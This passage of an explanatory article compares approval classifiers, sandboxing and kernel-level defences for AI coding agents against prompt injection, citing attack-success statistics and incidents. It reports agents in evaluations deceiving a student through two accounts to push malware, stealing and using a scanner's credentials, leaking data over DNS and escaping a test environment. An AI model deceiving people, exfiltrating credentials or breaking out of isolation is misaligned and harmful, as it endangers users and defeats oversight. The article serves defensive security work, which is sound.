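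However, the models resisted nearly every attack on their own, which left little for auto mode to prevent. With approval switched off, attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, or about two in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. An approval layer seems to matter more when the model is easier to fool. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's own automatic review.

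The result is also limited because the 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Even if none of 72 independent scenarios succeeds, up to about 5 per cent of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. The attackers had also developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. That made the test fair to all the newer models, but it didn't cover attackers who prepare for the agent their victim uses.

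In August 2026, two researchers prepared attacks against Opus 5 in auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that Johann Rehberger got hostile code to run in up to 80 per cent of his trials, and that in a few runs auto mode then blocked Claude's attempt to stop the hostile program. The other researcher, veganmosfet, got hostile code to run in some trials.

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger tried three variants five times each. The counts in Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* add up to ten successes in 15 attempts. With so small a sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 85 per cent. Even 42 per cent is far too high for someone whose job is opening hostile files. Rehberger's result doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' zero, because his attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios.

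Anthropic treated the attack as outside what it promises for auto mode. Rehberger paraphrases the company as calling auto mode a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Crosley reports that Anthropic also named operating-system isolation and control of outgoing network traffic as the real boundary, whereas The Next Web attributes that point to Rehberger. The point is consistent with Anthropic's documentation. Rehberger finds the reply hard to reconcile with the publicity given to the zero. Crosley considers the reply honest but thinks Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product.

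In early September, Anthropic stopped auto mode from approving certain attempts to get around network limits or obtain a cloud machine's credentials, and made it ask the user before the agent first reads a file outside its working folders. Crosley notes that Anthropic hasn't said whether either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

A user can't count on an agent to end a compromise that it has noticed, because the classifier may flag the agent's attempt to kill a program as destructive and block it. The user needs a way to shut everything down from outside, which is easy if the agent is working in a virtual machine that the user can delete.

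### What each kind of isolation prevents

Isolation usually combines a separate place to run code, limits on the network and the absence of valuable credentials. Each prevents a different harm.

An isolated environment keeps hostile code away from the user's files and other programs. The strongest common form is a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, the central part of an operating system. A container is lighter but shares the host computer's kernel, so hostile code that exploits a kernel flaw may escape. Protection also depends on how much of the agent runs inside the environment. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, while its file tools, hooks and connections to outside services still run directly on the user's computer. Running the whole harness in a container or virtual machine isolates those too.

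Network limits stop hostile code from downloading further parts or sending data out. They work best when the machine has no network connection. If the agent needs some connections, an administrator can permit a short list of destinations, but hostile code could send data out through any of them. Crosley describes an OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September 2026 through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The agent's network restrictions had left DNS open. A monitoring system raised an alarm about 12 minutes later. OpenAI then added blocks at two layers and limited which addresses its agents could look up.

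Keeping real credentials out of the sandbox limits what an attacker gains if the other barriers fail. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code on the web can publish code without holding the real credential. The sandbox contains only a restricted credential for a proxy, a server that passes requests on. The proxy checks each request, for example to make sure it changes only the permitted branch of the project, and then adds the real credential outside the sandbox. Code that takes over the sandbox can still misuse the permitted access during the session, but it can't steal the real credential.

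An Anthropic exercise shows why these limits have to hold even when the user appears to have approved an action. InfoQ (2026) reports that a phishing message persuaded an employee to ask Claude Code to fetch cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking whether the user wanted the action would only confirm that the employee had requested it. The theft would have failed if Claude had been unable to access the credentials or the network had blocked the outside address.

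### Restraints that hostile code can get around

Some precautions that look like isolation leave hostile code with the user's privileges, such as starting a suspect program with a cleared environment. Programs inherit named values, called environment variables, from whatever starts them, and developers often keep keys there. Clearing these values hides those keys from the program, but it still runs under the user's account, so it can open the user's files, including those that hold other keys, and connect to the network. Codex relied on this kind of precaution in two of its puzzle trials.

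If a tool loads hostile code into its own process (a running program with its own memory) and tries to block certain operations from there, the hostile code may be able to alter or bypass the check because it shares the tool's memory and permissions. The operating system grants permissions to the process as a whole, so it has no basis for treating the tool and the hostile code differently.

A similar problem arises when an agent can change the settings of the software that supervises it. A 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot let planted text make the agent turn off the harness's confirmation requests and then run the attacker's command. Isolation therefore has to be enforced by something that neither the agent nor the code it runs can modify, such as the kernel, a virtual machine or a separate computer.

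### The student and the scanner

Two incidents from July 2026 show how the environment affects the outcome when someone runs hostile code to examine it. In both, AI agents had written the code during tests of their hacking ability.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer of an open-source project that a proposed change contained code for installing malware. The change came from an agent running Claude Mythos 5, which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing with full internet access and its cyber safeguards off. The agent argued with Demir under one account and supported itself under another. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in his own sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it and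 confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the proposal.

Running the code helped Demir because the result didn't depend on anything its author had told him. Someone who refuses on principle to run untrusted code would have had only the source and the two accounts' arguments as evidence. SC Media reports no loss, but it doesn't describe his sandbox, so it is unclear how well the sandbox would have contained malware designed to escape.

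The other case is the malicious package that Mythos 5 published on the public Python registry during one of Anthropic's evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a security company's scanner installed the package. Hidden code ran during installation and sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up. Mythos 5 then used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic believes that the scanner treated packages from the registry as safe to install.

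Demir and the scanner both ran hostile code to judge it. The scanner's owner was compromised because the code could reach working credentials and send them out over the network. To guard against this, Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic Incident*, his company, StepSecurity, analyses packages in fresh sandboxes that it destroys afterwards, keeps production credentials out of them and records every outgoing connection. StepSecurity sells the monitoring software it uses, but the scanner's losses support the advice.

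The incident also involved an isolation failure on Anthropic's side. The evaluation was supposed to have no internet access, and the prompt told Claude that it had none, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the evaluation had noticed. A prompt can't enforce isolation, so administrators need to test that a machine is actually cut off. Anthropic later checked whether its other safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had first reported, and found that auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of them. Anthropic believes none of the three would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

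### Two measured defences

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested a combination of filters and isolation with CAI, a framework for agents that look for security flaws in other people's systems. Pages on a hostile web server contained text meant to make the agent run the attacker's commands. Without protection, 128 of 140 attempts succeeded (91 per cent), usually in under half a minute.

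The combined defense added four layers. The agent worked in a container, and filters looked for known patterns in web pages, in scripts the agent tried to save and in commands it was about to run. A language model helped judge harder cases. None of 140 attempts succeeded against the combination, and the checks added about 12 milliseconds of delay.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning didn't test the layers separately, so we can't tell which of them stopped the attacks. The filters probably contributed more than the container, which doesn't stop an agent from being misled. But the filters looked for features of the 14 attack designs in the test, each of which the researchers had tried ten times, so the zero success rate is weak evidence that the defence would stop new designs. The researchers call the defence fragile because any new ability of the model may open a way around it, and they warn that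 a flaw in the container software could let an attacker escape.

Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, built a defence called Argus that works inside the Linux kernel. Every program has to ask the kernel to open a file or a connection, so Argus can check what a command does, however the attacker has worded the text that led to it. It works as follows:

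1. Argus reads the user's request and lists the files and servers it names, with what the agent may do to each. Text that the agent reads later can't add to the list.
2. It lets routine operations inside the project go ahead.
3. It pauses riskier ones, such as sending data out or changing files elsewhere, until it has compared them with the list and with a standing list of permitted servers.
4. If the comparison doesn't settle the matter, a separate language model decides whether the operation fits the request.
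5. If the answer is no, Argus kills the process responsible and lets the agent carry on with its task.

Argus also tracks sensitive data. Once a program has read a stored key, it needs the language model's approval to send anything to a server the user didn't name.

Argus combines approval with one feature of isolation. It judges each operation, as an approval classifier does, but runs under a different user account and outside the agent's processes, where the agent can't reach it. Kashyap and colleagues' tests included 15 scenarios in which planted text told the agent to shut Argus down, and this attack never succeeded with any of the four models they tested.

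The full test had 126 attack scenarios. The researchers ran each one five times per model and counted the attack as successful if any run succeeded. On average Argus had a "defence success rate" of 74.1 per cent, but that includes attacks the models would have resisted anyway. The table instead gives the attacker's success rates and excludes the 15 attempts to shut Argus down.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | With Argus, attacks through a local file | Harmless runs flagged |
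|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 53.3% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 80.0% | 27.9% |

(Kashyap and colleagues give 38.9 per cent for GPT-5.1 with Argus. Their results for each kind of attack show that this figure, unlike the one without Argus, includes the shutdown attempts.)

Argus cut the average attack success rate from 54.5 to 27.2 per cent, and agents completed almost as many tasks as before. It did best against attacks that made the agent execute the attacker's commands, stopping all of them on three models and 14 of 15 on GLM-5.2. It did much worse when the planted text was in a local file, which is how a hostile artifact usually reaches an agent. At the kernel level, a file read looks the same whether the user or an attacker wanted it, so Argus depended heavily on the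 language model's judgment.

Kashyap and colleagues also compared Argus with other defences on GPT-5.1. Marking untrusted text or telling the model to ignore instructions in it had almost no effect. CaMeL, which restricts what the agent can do with untrusted data, defeated 54.8 per cent of attacks, close to Argus's 61.1 per cent. But agents using CaMeL finished only 77 per cent of their tasks, compared with 98 per cent for Argus.

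Neither study tests a sealed virtual machine without credentials. Such a machine would prevent the theft of keys because it would contain none. Argus is designed for a harder situation, in which the agent works on a machine with valuable files and needs some of them.

### What isolation leaves open

For anyone inspecting artifacts, the main gap in these protections is false verdicts. An agent in a fully isolated machine can still report that a hostile package is harmless, and the user may then install it on a laptop that holds many keys. Kashyap and colleagues exclude a related problem from Argus's guarantees: attacks that use only permitted operations, such as writing false content into a file that the user asked the agent to edit. A false inspection report fits this description because the user asked the agent to write the report.

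If the agent can change the user's project from inside the sandbox, hostile code can also alter files that the user will later run outside it. Anthropic warns that a session with access to the harness's configuration may leave settings that take effect, without isolation, the next time the user starts Claude Code. Having the agent work on a copy of the project that the user discards afterwards avoids this, but any fixes the agent made are lost unless someone reviews them and copies them out.

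Isolation also doesn't keep what the agent reads private. Everything it reads goes to the company that runs the model, unless the user runs the model locally, as Hugging Face did.

The barrier can also fail. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Most attackers who publish malicious packages presumably don't have such a flaw. Ordinary teams seem more likely to suffer a misconfiguration like the one that let Mythos 5 onto the internet during an evaluation.

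### Three views of how much protection is enough

Anthropic considers layered approval good enough for ordinary work. It argues that sandboxes are laborious because each new ability has to be configured and anything that needs the network or the user's own machine breaks the isolation. Many developers respond by turning approval off and working without any protection, and auto mode is a clear improvement for them. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it acknowledges elsewhere that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate".

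This view is reasonable for a developer working on familiar code, where the agent's own mistakes are probably a bigger danger than an attacker. It is much weaker for inspection. People ask an agent to inspect an artifact because they don't trust it, so the artifact is far more likely to be hostile than the files in ordinary work, and its author may have tested it against the same agent.

Willison and Rehberger consider a sandbox the only safe way to run agents if there is any risk of a targeted attack. They would also restrict outgoing traffic, monitor the agent, and keep home folders, login keys and cloud credentials away from it. Crosley largely agrees but would leave auto mode on inside the sandbox because it still prevents some accidents.

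Crosley also relays an objection from the cryptographer Matthew Green that agents need outside information to be useful, so a sandbox needs an opening, and some model then has to judge what goes through it. This is a serious problem for a long project that draws on a company's internal systems. It matters less for inspection, because an agent seldom needs the user's credentials to explain a stranger's repository or run its tests, and often needs no network once it has the files.

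The AI Now Institute advises against using agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. It objects to any agent that takes in untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, if an automated system uses its output unchecked, or if people rely on its output for security or safety decisions. The institute doesn't consider human oversight a sufficient safeguard, because it predicts that tired or rushed people will approve whatever the agent proposes. Anthropic's study of paid testers supports this prediction, although Anthropic used the result to argue for a classifier.

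The institute's Friendly Fire experiment is good evidence against relying on approval, but it doesn't show that isolation fails, because the agents ran directly on the host machine. The stronger argument for the institute's advice is its condition about output. Isolation can't prevent false verdicts, and the institute's position is the only one of the three that deals with them.

Applied strictly, that condition would rule out most uses of an analysis agent, since people ask for a verdict to decide something. It would also have drawbacks that the institute doesn't weigh, such as losing the time that agents saved Hugging Face's responders. The alternatives to an agent make mistakes as well. An organisation could address much of the concern with a narrower rule that lets an agent raise an alarm about a file by itself but requires other evidence before releasing a file the agent finds harmless.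 The organisation would still get false alarms and have to check them.
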